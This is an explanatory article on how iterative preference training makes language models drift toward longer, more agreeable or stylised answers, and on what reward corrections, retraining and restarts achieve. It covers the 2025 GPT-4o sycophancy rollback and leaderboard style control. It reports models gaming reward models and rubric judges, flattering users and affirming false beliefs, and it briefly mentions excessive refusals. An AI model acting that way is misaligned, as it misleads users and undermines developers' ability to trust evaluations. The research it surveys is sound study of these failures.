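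The cycles are partly an artefact of the method used to build the matrices, which picks one attribute at random for each pair of answers, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and turns the two scores on it into a choice probability. Comparing different pairs on different attributes can create a cycle even if every rater has a consistent overall ranking. The experiment also involved no language model training, so it tests how the equations behave on realistic numbers, not whether real training follows them. Collapse onto the top-ranked answer looks like the more relevant danger, since ranked prompts outnumbered cyclic ones by about 40 to 1.

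### What can slow or reverse the drift

Once more than half of a policy's answers show a feature, its further spread leaves fewer preference pairs that can provide information about it, because fewer pairs are mixed, with the feature in one answer but not the other. If the two answers are drawn independently from a policy that shows the feature with frequency p, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p). This share is 42% when p is 30%, peaks at 50% when p is 50%, and falls to 27% when p is 84% and 2% when p is 99%.

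This scarcity makes the reward model's estimate of the gap noisier, although with unlimited data it would still learn the same gap. Suppose raters choose the feature in 62% of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. At p = 99%, a round with 10,000 pairs has about 200 mixed ones, enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.15. A round with 1,000 pairs has only about 20, and the standard error of 0.46 is nearly as large as the gap. The reward model might then learn a gap that is much too small, too large, or of the wrong sign. Scarcity therefore makes late rounds less predictable, but it slows drift only if the reward model's estimate shrinks toward zero when evidence is weak.

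The argument also applies only to features that an answer either has or lacks. It doesn't apply to length, because one answer in almost every pair is longer than the other, however long both have become.

Two answers from the same policy tend to be alike. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, measured the textual similarity of chosen and rejected answers at 0.86 when a Mistral model had written both, against 0.64 for the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, which come from many different models. When they trained on the model's own answers, using the same kind of reward model to rank them, the resulting policy wrote 2,198 characters on average, against 1,623 with the dataset's answers. This suggests that similarity between answers doesn't reliably limit growth in length, though the comparison covers only one round. Shen and colleagues suspect that DPO pushes the policy too hard when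 it has to separate two nearly identical answers, both of which the policy assigns high probability, but they didn't isolate that cause.

A change in what raters want limits the drift more strongly. Many people who like a detailed answer dislike a rambling one, and many users objected when a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering. But these objections can affect training only if the reward model learns to score such responses lower.

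Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.01 for each extra word. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, then at strength 1 the average answer grows by 25 words per round and reaches 325 after five rounds. Now suppose raters like answers best at 250 words and rate shorter or longer ones lower. A reward model trained on answers of around 200 words may have learned only that longer is better, and if the developer never retrains it, the answers will pass 250 words without any penalty.

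A reward model that captured the whole curve, by subtracting (length − 250)²/10,000, would have the same slope at 200 words, but the average would go to 217, 225, 230, 233 and 236 words and never pass 250. If a developer switched to this reward after the answers had already reached 325 words, the next round would bring the average back to 300. Retraining can stop or reverse the drift, but it returns the policy to the length that raters prefer, which is still too long if more careful readers would have chosen 150 words.

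### Frozen reward models and growing answers

Several experiments from 2024 and 2025 ran DPO repeatedly with a fixed reward model. Their setup is close to the simple derivation because each round starts from the previous round's weights and the reward model isn't retrained on the new, longer answers.

The clearest evidence on multiple training rounds comes from *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). They started with OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of answers. Each round started from the latest policy and also used it as the reference. In the second and third rounds, the policy wrote the answers itself. They tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with its own.

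Answers averaged 1,376 characters before training, about 2,060 after one round, and about 5,600 by the third, compared with roughly 2,050 for the GPT-4 baseline. The extra rounds raised the raw win rate to 57.6%, partly through length, but a version of the score that adjusts for length was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model as judge, the score fell from 22.1% after one round of DPO to 18.1% after three. Liu and colleagues describe the long answers as containing meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

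New answers from the latest policy brought significant improvement, while additional passes through the first round's data did not, so longer training alone does not explain the gains. Without a check on length, the new answers also made further drift possible.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found slower growth in answer length over four rounds. They first applied DPO to a Mistral-based model using 10,000 labeled pairs, then ran each further round on 5,000 new prompts. When a separate, frozen reward model labeled the new pairs, the average answer grew from 1,409 to 1,709 characters. When the latest policy's own implicit reward labeled them, a method called SPA, it grew to 2,412. SPA drifted further even though its penalty was ten times heavier, so optimisation strength doesn't explain the difference. One plausible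 reason is that a policy that labels its own answers will reward the habits it already has, and it gets no outside labels after the first round.

Features other than length also changed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the most prominent features in each answer, such as conciseness, vividness or a particular tone, and compared their frequencies with those in the initial DPO model's answers. Under both methods, the mix of features had diverged from the initial model's by the end. This doesn't establish that the policies moved towards features that are easy to judge, because divergence measures only how much the mix changed. A policy that had become better at giving background knowledge would diverge too.

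These results may also overstate how general the problem is, because Liu's and Kim's models both descend from Mistral 7B. When Shen and colleagues ran repeated DPO on different models, two later versions of Mistral 7B had severe length problems, while stronger models generally had milder ones. This is consistent with the derivation, since the reward has less effect on length when a model's answers vary less in length. The experiments show that a carried-over reference and a frozen reward can multiply the length of answers within three rounds, but not that this is typical.

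### Retraining the reward model each round

A developer can also collect new preferences on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as Anthropic did in 2022. Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of this retraining and which of the four things carried over from earlier rounds matter most.

The researchers ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a simulated environment for preference training. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. In each round, it labeled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers also used it to measure true quality. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

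In the first round, the learned reward soon diverged from the larger model's. Once the policy had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, its true score fell sharply and became negative. In later rounds, the true score stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between learned and true reward narrowed. The gains shrank with each round and mostly stopped after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

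Keeping the preference data from every round worked best. Part of that lead comes from having more data, since by round four the reward model had four times as many pairs as one trained only on the latest batch. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than in the first round, so labels on the answers that an optimised policy actually gives helped even without more data. Averaging earlier reward models, or combining their scores, was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, though combining scores helped more at 160 million parameters.

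The starting policy also made a large difference. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable option. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this partly to falling entropy, since a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves the optimiser few alternatives to favour. Starting from a point between the old and new weights produced steady improvement on average, but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

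These results support retraining as a way to correct errors that the reward model adds. They provide little evidence about errors in the labels, because the larger reward model, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, may overvalue length or agreement. If it does, a smaller model that fits it better will reproduce that bias more exactly, and the measured over-optimisation will fall while the policy drifts.

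If a reward gap of 0.5 includes 0.3 from raters' expressed preferences and 0.2 from reward model error, perfect retraining removes the 0.2. With a carried-over reference at strength 1, agreement in the wall example then reaches 66% after five rounds instead of 84%. With a restart each round, it stays at 37%. Retraining and restarting therefore address different parts of the problem, and Wolf and colleagues' most reliable configuration used both. They did not report how length or any other surface feature changed, so it is unknown whether their policies drifted in this sense.

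### Restarting from the original model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between restarting and carrying on. They gave a model a trait, trained the next model on its answers, and repeated the process to see whether the trait grew. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

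The first experiments used plain imitation, in which each new model starts from the original and learns to reproduce its predecessor's answers, with no preferences involved. Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The few cases of amplification in chat training did not replicate reliably. When the researchers repeated one that involved sycophancy, keeping the first model and changing only the random seed for later ones, the increase recurred in 5 of 10 runs. When they also retrained the first model, it recurred in none.

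This roughly matches the derivation's prediction for a reward gap of zero. A perfect copy of a model has the same log-odds for every feature, and an imperfect copy loses some of what was unusual about the original. Training on a model's own output does not by itself push a trait in one direction.

The DPO experiments, which trained on preferences, gave a different result. Each round treated answers from the latest policy as chosen and answers from the original model as rejected, with the latest policy supplying both the starting weights and the reference. Two of the traits, a superstitious optimism about luck and a mystical, effusive tone, grew stronger over successive rounds in many configurations and became extreme in some runs. The judge still rated most of the answers as coherent, though average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle in one representative run. In most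 cases the model's wording became more varied at first, so the trait's spread can't be explained by the policy settling on a single answer.

When each round restarted from the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared. In one exception, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, the trait stopped growing after the second round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, scores could keep rising until they reached the top of the scale. This matches the derivation, where the figure reaches 84% after five rounds with carry-over but stays at 41% with restarts.

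Instead of collecting human judgments for this experiment, Roe and colleagues set the labels so that the newer model's answers always won, to imitate users who consistently prefer the latest model. Real preferences for surface features are much weaker, closer to 57 choices in 100, and real raters can turn against an extreme trait. The experiment therefore tests the effects of a consistent preference but can't show how common such preferences are.

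This evidence has two other limits. Restarting changed the weights and the reference together, so we cannot tell from the results whether the drift comes through one or the other. The DPO runs tested luck, the mystical tone, misalignment and misanthropy, but not sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues mention as a likely candidate because users may keep preferring agreeable answers. The mystical tone is at least a surface feature in the sense used here, and the effect appeared across a wide range of settings, whereas under imitation it appeared only in isolated cases.

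### When drift accumulates, levels off or reverses

One formula covers most of these cases. Let the reward gap vary from round to round, and let α again be the weight of the latest policy in the reference. In the idealised setting,

log-odds now = original log-odds + (1/β) · (latest gap + α · previous gap + α² · the gap before that + …)

Drift accumulates when the gap keeps the same sign from round to round and α is close to 1. The sign is more likely to stay the same if the reward model is frozen or if the raters' tastes don't change as the answers change. These conditions hold for Liu and colleagues' growing answers and for Roe and colleagues' continual DPO runs, which were designed to meet them.

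Drift levels off if the gap shrinks to zero or if α is well below 1. In the first case, the policy stops changing once raters no longer want more of the feature, though by then it can be far from the original model. In the second, raters may still want more, but the pull towards the original model balances the push from the reward.

A carried-over reference also makes drift hard to undo, because removing the bias from the reward reverses drift on its own only when the reference still includes the original model. Suppose that at α = 1 agreement has reached 84% after five rounds, and the developer then corrects the reward model so that the gap is zero. Agreement stays at 84%, because a neutral reward doesn't shift the policy in either direction. Returning it to 30% would take five rounds with a gap of −0.5, which means a reward that favours corrections. At α = 0.5, agreement would have reached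 only 53% after the first five rounds, and with a zero gap it would fall to 41% and then 35% in the next two. With a full restart, it would return to 30% after one round with a zero gap.

Restarting the policy discards useful changes along with unwanted ones, so the policy has to relearn earlier gains in accuracy from the new reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the restarted policies still achieved the best results, but four rounds with a small model may not be enough for this disadvantage to appear.

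A restart can also carry over the last chat model's habits if the developer prepares the "original" model by training it on that model's answers. Roe and colleagues found that imitation can preserve a trait almost unchanged for at least 20 cycles when there is enough data. In the wall example, a new model that faithfully copies the first round's policy would start at 41% agreement, and one round of preference training would take it to 54%, as if the reference had carried over.

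## What happens when one feature is corrected

Restarting limits the drift of every feature, including the useful ones. A developer who knows which feature is the problem can instead target it by changing the preference data, removing the feature from the reward, or penalising it during policy training. All three methods usually reduce the target feature, but they can also change other features, and standard tests of reward models rarely show those changes.

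### Changing the data

In the earlier example, the correct answer was always the longer one, so the data fixed only the sum of the points for correctness (a) and length (b), a + b = 1. The developer can get a second equation by adding counterfactual pairs that differ only in length and labeling them at random. The best fit for those pairs is b = 0, so a must be 1.

This works only if the reward model can recognise correctness. A model that can measure only length has to fit a single length bonus to both kinds of pair. In the example where raters cared only about correctness, longer answers win 65% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the added ones. With equal numbers of each, the length bonus falls from 0.63 to 0.31, and it takes many more added pairs to bring it near zero.

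Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on counterfactual pairs, and disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. A cruder method is to balance the existing data so that longer answers no longer win more often. In a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, balancing weakened the link between length and reward but also removed the justified part of the preference for length. Overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

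### Taking the feature out of the reward

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

f is a smooth curve fitted to a plot of reward against length. Huang and colleagues published this method in 2025 as post-hoc reward calibration. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

A curve fitted across prompts also picks up score differences between prompts, which the comparisons don't determine. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words, which both score 0, and another has answers of 400 and 420 words, which both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to the four points rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that line creates a bias against length, because it penalises the longer answer to each prompt by 0.2 relative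 to the shorter one.

Lamparth and colleagues found something similar in practice. They applied the method to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. They compared the method with Fein and colleagues' own correction, which changes the reward model's internal activations instead of its scores.

That second method uses a linear probe. The researchers recorded the last layer's activations (a long list of numbers) for verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. For a new answer with activations h, the correction removes the component along that direction:

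corrected h = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1 it removes the whole component, and the reward model computes its score from what is left.

The table gives averages over the five reward models. The correlations are between length and reward, ignoring their sign.

| | Uncorrected | Fitted curve | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within prompts, open-ended questions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
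| Correlation within prompts, maths | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen maths answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The fitted curve cut the correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the open-ended prompts together. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation grew slightly. The four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on open-ended questions and longer ones in maths.

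The probe did better, though its advantage in maths accuracy came almost entirely from the old DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On open-ended questions, a length-adjusted comparison favoured the answers chosen after the probe correction for four of the five reward models. The exception, the Allen Institute's model, shows that removing a correlation with length doesn't guarantee better answers. The probe brought the model's correlation with length close to zero, but its new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its old ones.

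Fein and colleagues also checked that their corrections did little damage to general accuracy. With the length probe, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They accepted any loss below five points, which is generous, since five points is about the spread among the top five reward models.

The strength of the correction, α, also matters, and the best value differs between models. One Skywork model's preferred confidence label for an answer correlated with whether it had ranked the right answer first. This correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then vanished at α = 1.5. The Allen Institute's model was best at α = 0.5 and worse than its uncorrected version at α = 1. A preference for confidence is partly a bias and partly information about which answers are right.

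The probe did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues could not find a setting that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement along roughly the same direction.

Developers can instead build the correction into reward learning by adding a term to the loss:

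Bradley–Terry loss + γ · dependence between reward and feature

The weight γ sets how strongly training reduces the dependence between the reward score and the feature. Methods described as causal often use this kind of term, though independence in a dataset does not establish that the feature no longer affects the score. Lamparth and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used such a term to bring the score's correlations with several features close to zero on its test data. That work did not measure how a policy trained on the corrected reward would behave.

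### Penalties during training

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word or token while the policy trains, so the reward becomes r(x, y) − λ · length. DPO can include an equivalent term in its loss. When Park and colleagues added this term, answers became shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings. Part of that may be an artefact of how the implicit reward is calculated, which is by adding up one term per token.

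Sycophancy needs a different kind of penalty, since a developer wants less agreement only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from rising above the reference policy's rate, where "smallest" means the lowest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise produce. The answer is to subtract a constant from the reward of every agreeing answer:

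λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

As in the earlier formula, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(r/β), of agreeing and correcting answers.

A policy can differ from the trained one in how often it agrees, and in its mix of agreeing answers and its mix of corrections. The divergence between the two policies is the sum of one term for each of these two differences. The second term can be zero, so the closest allowed policy changes only the overall rate of agreement and keeps the same mix of answers within each group. Subtracting the same constant from the reward of every agreeing answer changes the policy in this way.

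In the Great Wall example, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 30% at any optimisation strength. Usually, though, the right penalty depends on the strength. In the example with a few excellent corrections, it is 0.76 at strength 0.5, 0.27 at strength 1 and zero at strength 2, because by then agreement is already falling without a penalty.

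The penalty holds agreement with false beliefs at its starting rate, so any sycophancy already in the reference policy remains. Applying it requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all false-belief prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement constant but allows agreement to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

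A mistake in the agreement detector can undo the correction. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a view implicitly or through selective framing, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten and the developer applies the penalty of 0.5 to the rest, agreement rises from 30% to 41% at strength 4 and to 87% at strength 10. At strength 10, detected agreement falls from 27% to 5%, because nearly all the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

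Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. The general approach has some support from a 2024 experiment they cite, in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal version keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty.

### Why stored answers cannot certify a correction

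Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. But users see answers from the policy trained with the corrected reward, and those answers may combine features differently.

The covariance rule for optimisation explains why this matters. If a developer subtracts λ · length from the reward, a slight increase in λ changes any other feature at the rate

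−(1/β) · Cov(feature, length)

where the covariance is over the current policy's own answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain a hedge such as "I'm not certain", and the hedged answers are all 30 words longer than the others. The covariance is then 7.5 words. With a penalty of 0.01 per word at strength 1, the share of hedged answers falls from 50% to about 43%, although nobody set out to discourage hedging. In another policy, whose confident answers are the long ones, the same penalty would make hedging more common.

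Lamparth and colleagues turn this observation into an impossibility result. In their example, the reward combines length, confidence and true quality, and a correction removes length. They apply the correction to four reference policies in which these three are correlated differently. The reward model, the correction and the stored answers are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them is also the same, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each stored answer. Yet the outcome of training is different for each policy.

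The outcomes come from comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original reward:

| True quality | No other surface feature changes | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The results of some other corrections depend on the data used to fit them, for example on whether people or a language model supplied the labels.

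"Bias substitution" is defined as any change in another surface feature, including a decrease, although the name suggests that one bias replaces another. In the case that counts as harmful substitution in the proof, length and confidence rise and fall together, so removing the reward for length lowers both. Quality falls a little, but no new bias appears.

Stored answers are still useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A developer can use such scores to choose between reward models, but not to confirm that a particular correction worked. If the stored answers come from the reference policy itself, the developer can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable under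 strong optimisation, when the trained policy often produces answers that are rare in the sample.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test whether substitution occurs in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model already tuned for chat. They used the Llama-based Skywork reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

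They then measured factual accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, where the model also had to output a confidence level. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
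| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With a penalty of 8, answers became shorter and more confident, and they were wrong more often. Multiple-choice results did not get worse, and the changes in sycophancy were not statistically significant. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so preference training alone did not cause the rise in confidence and errors.

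Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so the policy can recover some of its lost reward by sounding sure. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the reward model scored the new answers higher for their confidence. Confidence rose by only 4 points while quiz accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy, which a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain.

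The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%. Each run included 1,000 questions, so sampling error within a run is small, and the interval's width must come mostly from differences between the four runs.

The milder penalty brought answers back to 188 tokens, close to the 192 before training, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can damage accuracy, but weaker evidence that merely cancelling the growth in length would do so.

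This case covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. In another case that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the outcome was different: Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed length penalty with PPO to three other models, and win rates still declined late in training. They identified excessive refusals as the remaining problem by reading answers, but did not compare how often refusals occurred with and without the penalty.

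### Why features move together

Some features are linked because of what an answer has to do. Agreeing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon takes one sentence, while correcting the user usually requires an explanation. Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between agreement and length in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average. Sycophancy had no reliable link with length when the researchers measured it by each model's separate one-word verdict.

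If the first result carries over to training, a length penalty will push slightly towards endorsement. However, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity also made it more sycophantic, and that a detector built for either exploit detected the other. Whether a length correction raises or lowers sycophancy may therefore depend on the policy, the reward model and the type of question.

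A model's uncertainty affects both how long its answers are and how confident they sound. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. Cutting length removes this sign of uncertainty but doesn't make the model any less uncertain.

Making a model warmer can make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on conversations in a warmer style, without any preference training. The models became about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs, and their answers became shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. A reward for friendliness could also lead models to affirm false beliefs more often, even if no rater had preferred a false answer. Removing that reward might make answers more accurate, but also colder than users want.

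### Correcting one bias per round

Developers often notice a bias only after training and correct it in the next round. When features are linked, correcting one can create a bias in another, which then needs its own correction.

In the hedging example, the length penalty reduces hedged answers from 50% to 43%. Suppose the developer notices the overconfidence and makes the learned reward neutral about hedging, but keeps the length penalty. If the next round uses the trained policy as its reference, hedging falls again, to 35%, because the penalty still applies to the 30 words each hedge adds. To hold the rate steady, the developer would have to add a bonus of 0.3 for hedging to offset the penalty. Restarting from the original model stops the losses from accumulating, but the rate still settles at 43%.

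Correcting several features at once avoids some of this substitution, if the developer has listed the right ones. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a check for substitution can rule it out only among the features it measures. They cite 2023 image-recognition research in which removing a model's reliance on one known shortcut increased its reliance on another that the researchers had not labelled.

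They therefore recommend testing a correction by running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different reference policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from re-tests they ran themselves. For another 12, the published results show better answers from the trained policy but omit the changes in a stated list of other surface features. For the remaining 13, the published results don't include the trained policy's true quality.

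A correction counts as successful only if it leaves every other surface feature unchanged, within measurement error. Few useful changes to a language model would pass that test, so a correction that doesn't pass may still be useful. The 12 corrections that improved answers are probably worth having for most developers. It is more troubling that none of the 30 papers in the survey measured the trained policy's expressed confidence, because hedging is one of the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

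### Replacing the raters

Many of these biases begin with human choices, so another option is to get the preference labels from a different source. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports this because it traces sycophancy to the preference data. Their argument holds only if the new labels are less biased.

Language models used as judges often rate answers differently from people. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more agreeable answer far more often than people did. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges favoured verbose answers and responded to length differently from human raters. A length correction fitted to an AI judge's labels may therefore not fit human preferences.

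Written rubrics divide the judgment into smaller questions, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects. This makes a vague preference for impressive answers harder to express, but a rubric can still reward length. In a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues describe, criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Criteria that required something to be absent had no such link with length, but they carried too little weight to offset this effect, and answers grew longer during training.

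The policy also learned to satisfy the judge that applied the rubric. The share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Typically, the rubric judge had credited answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or implied something without stating it. Judges working without the rubric rated the trained policy about one point higher than the original on a seven-point scale for completeness, but lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. Those ratings come from a single training run. A simple explanation may be that the rubric listed mostly things to include, so the policy learned to include more.

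Checkable rewards offer the best protection against sycophancy about facts, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user gets no reward if it doesn't match the known solution, however warm the wording. Shapira and colleagues note that a bias towards agreement would then come from a mistake in the checker, which a developer can find and fix, rather than from what people like.

This protection covers only what the checker tests. Answers can still get longer, and some of that length is useful work. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on reasoning models in which length grew along with exploration during training and a constant length penalty made performance worse. The checker also doesn't assess tone or layout, so these can drift with whatever style the correct answers happen to have. For a question such as whether to apologise to a friend, there is no solution to compare with, so developers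 have to rely on a rubric, a judge or a rater.

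## User feedback and public leaderboards as training targets

When a question has no known solution to check against, a developer with a released model can use feedback from the people who asked it. The developer can turn their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward, and can use their reactions to a trial version to decide whether to release it. Developers can also use votes on public leaderboards to choose between candidate models, and can train on those votes as preference pairs.

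A thumbs rating differs from a preference pair because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. The simplest way to fit a reward model to such ratings is to assume

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x, y)))

In the Bradley–Terry formula, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, but it doesn't when a reward model is trained on thumbs-up clicks. If people who ask for birthday poems click thumbs-up more readily than people who ask about tax, the reward model has to separate that difference from the quality of the answers.

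Users who give thumbs ratings are rating responses to their own prompts. If Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture is right, these ratings favor agreement more than ratings from strangers would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

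OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records a user's first reaction to an answer, so it can't reflect whether the advice later turned out badly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weight on each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and likely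 amplified the shift.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an invented example shows how such changes can combine badly. Suppose the original mix of rewards scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 below a correction, and each of three changes raises agreement's score by 0.2. A policy that starts at 30% agreement and trains at strength 10 ends at 0.3% with none of the changes, 2% with one, 14% with two and 54% with all three. The third change is the same size as the others, but it raises agreement's score above that of a correction.

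Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

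The A/B test could not have been an independent check, because OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, and the update had just added thumbs ratings to the reward. A model trained to earn approval should score well on those ratings even if its answers are no better.

The episode is strong evidence about testing. Live users preferred a version that its developer withdrew within days, and the people who noticed a problem beforehand were testers whose impressions did not fit any metric. The evidence about causes is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post gives the weights on the reward signals, the rate of sycophancy before and after the update, or the result of retraining without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from user ratings. A single update at one company also can't show how often such ratings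 have this effect.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with behavior or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional trial phase before some releases so that users could give feedback. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities. That choice would reduce the pooling of different tastes, but a user who picks a supportive personality may still get agreement when a correction would be more useful.

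### How votes become a score

The best-known public leaderboard is the voting site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its operator fits the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer:

log-odds that model A beats model B = s_A − s_B

The published ratings are these scores, rescaled. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led the second by 7 points. That lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons between the two. The first and tenth models were 26 points apart, so a small advantage in style could change a model's rank considerably.

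The operator addressed this in 2024 with a method it calls style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the research group that then ran the site added four terms to the fit:

log-odds = s_A − s_B + c₁ · length difference + c₂ · list difference + c₃ · header difference + c₄ · bold difference

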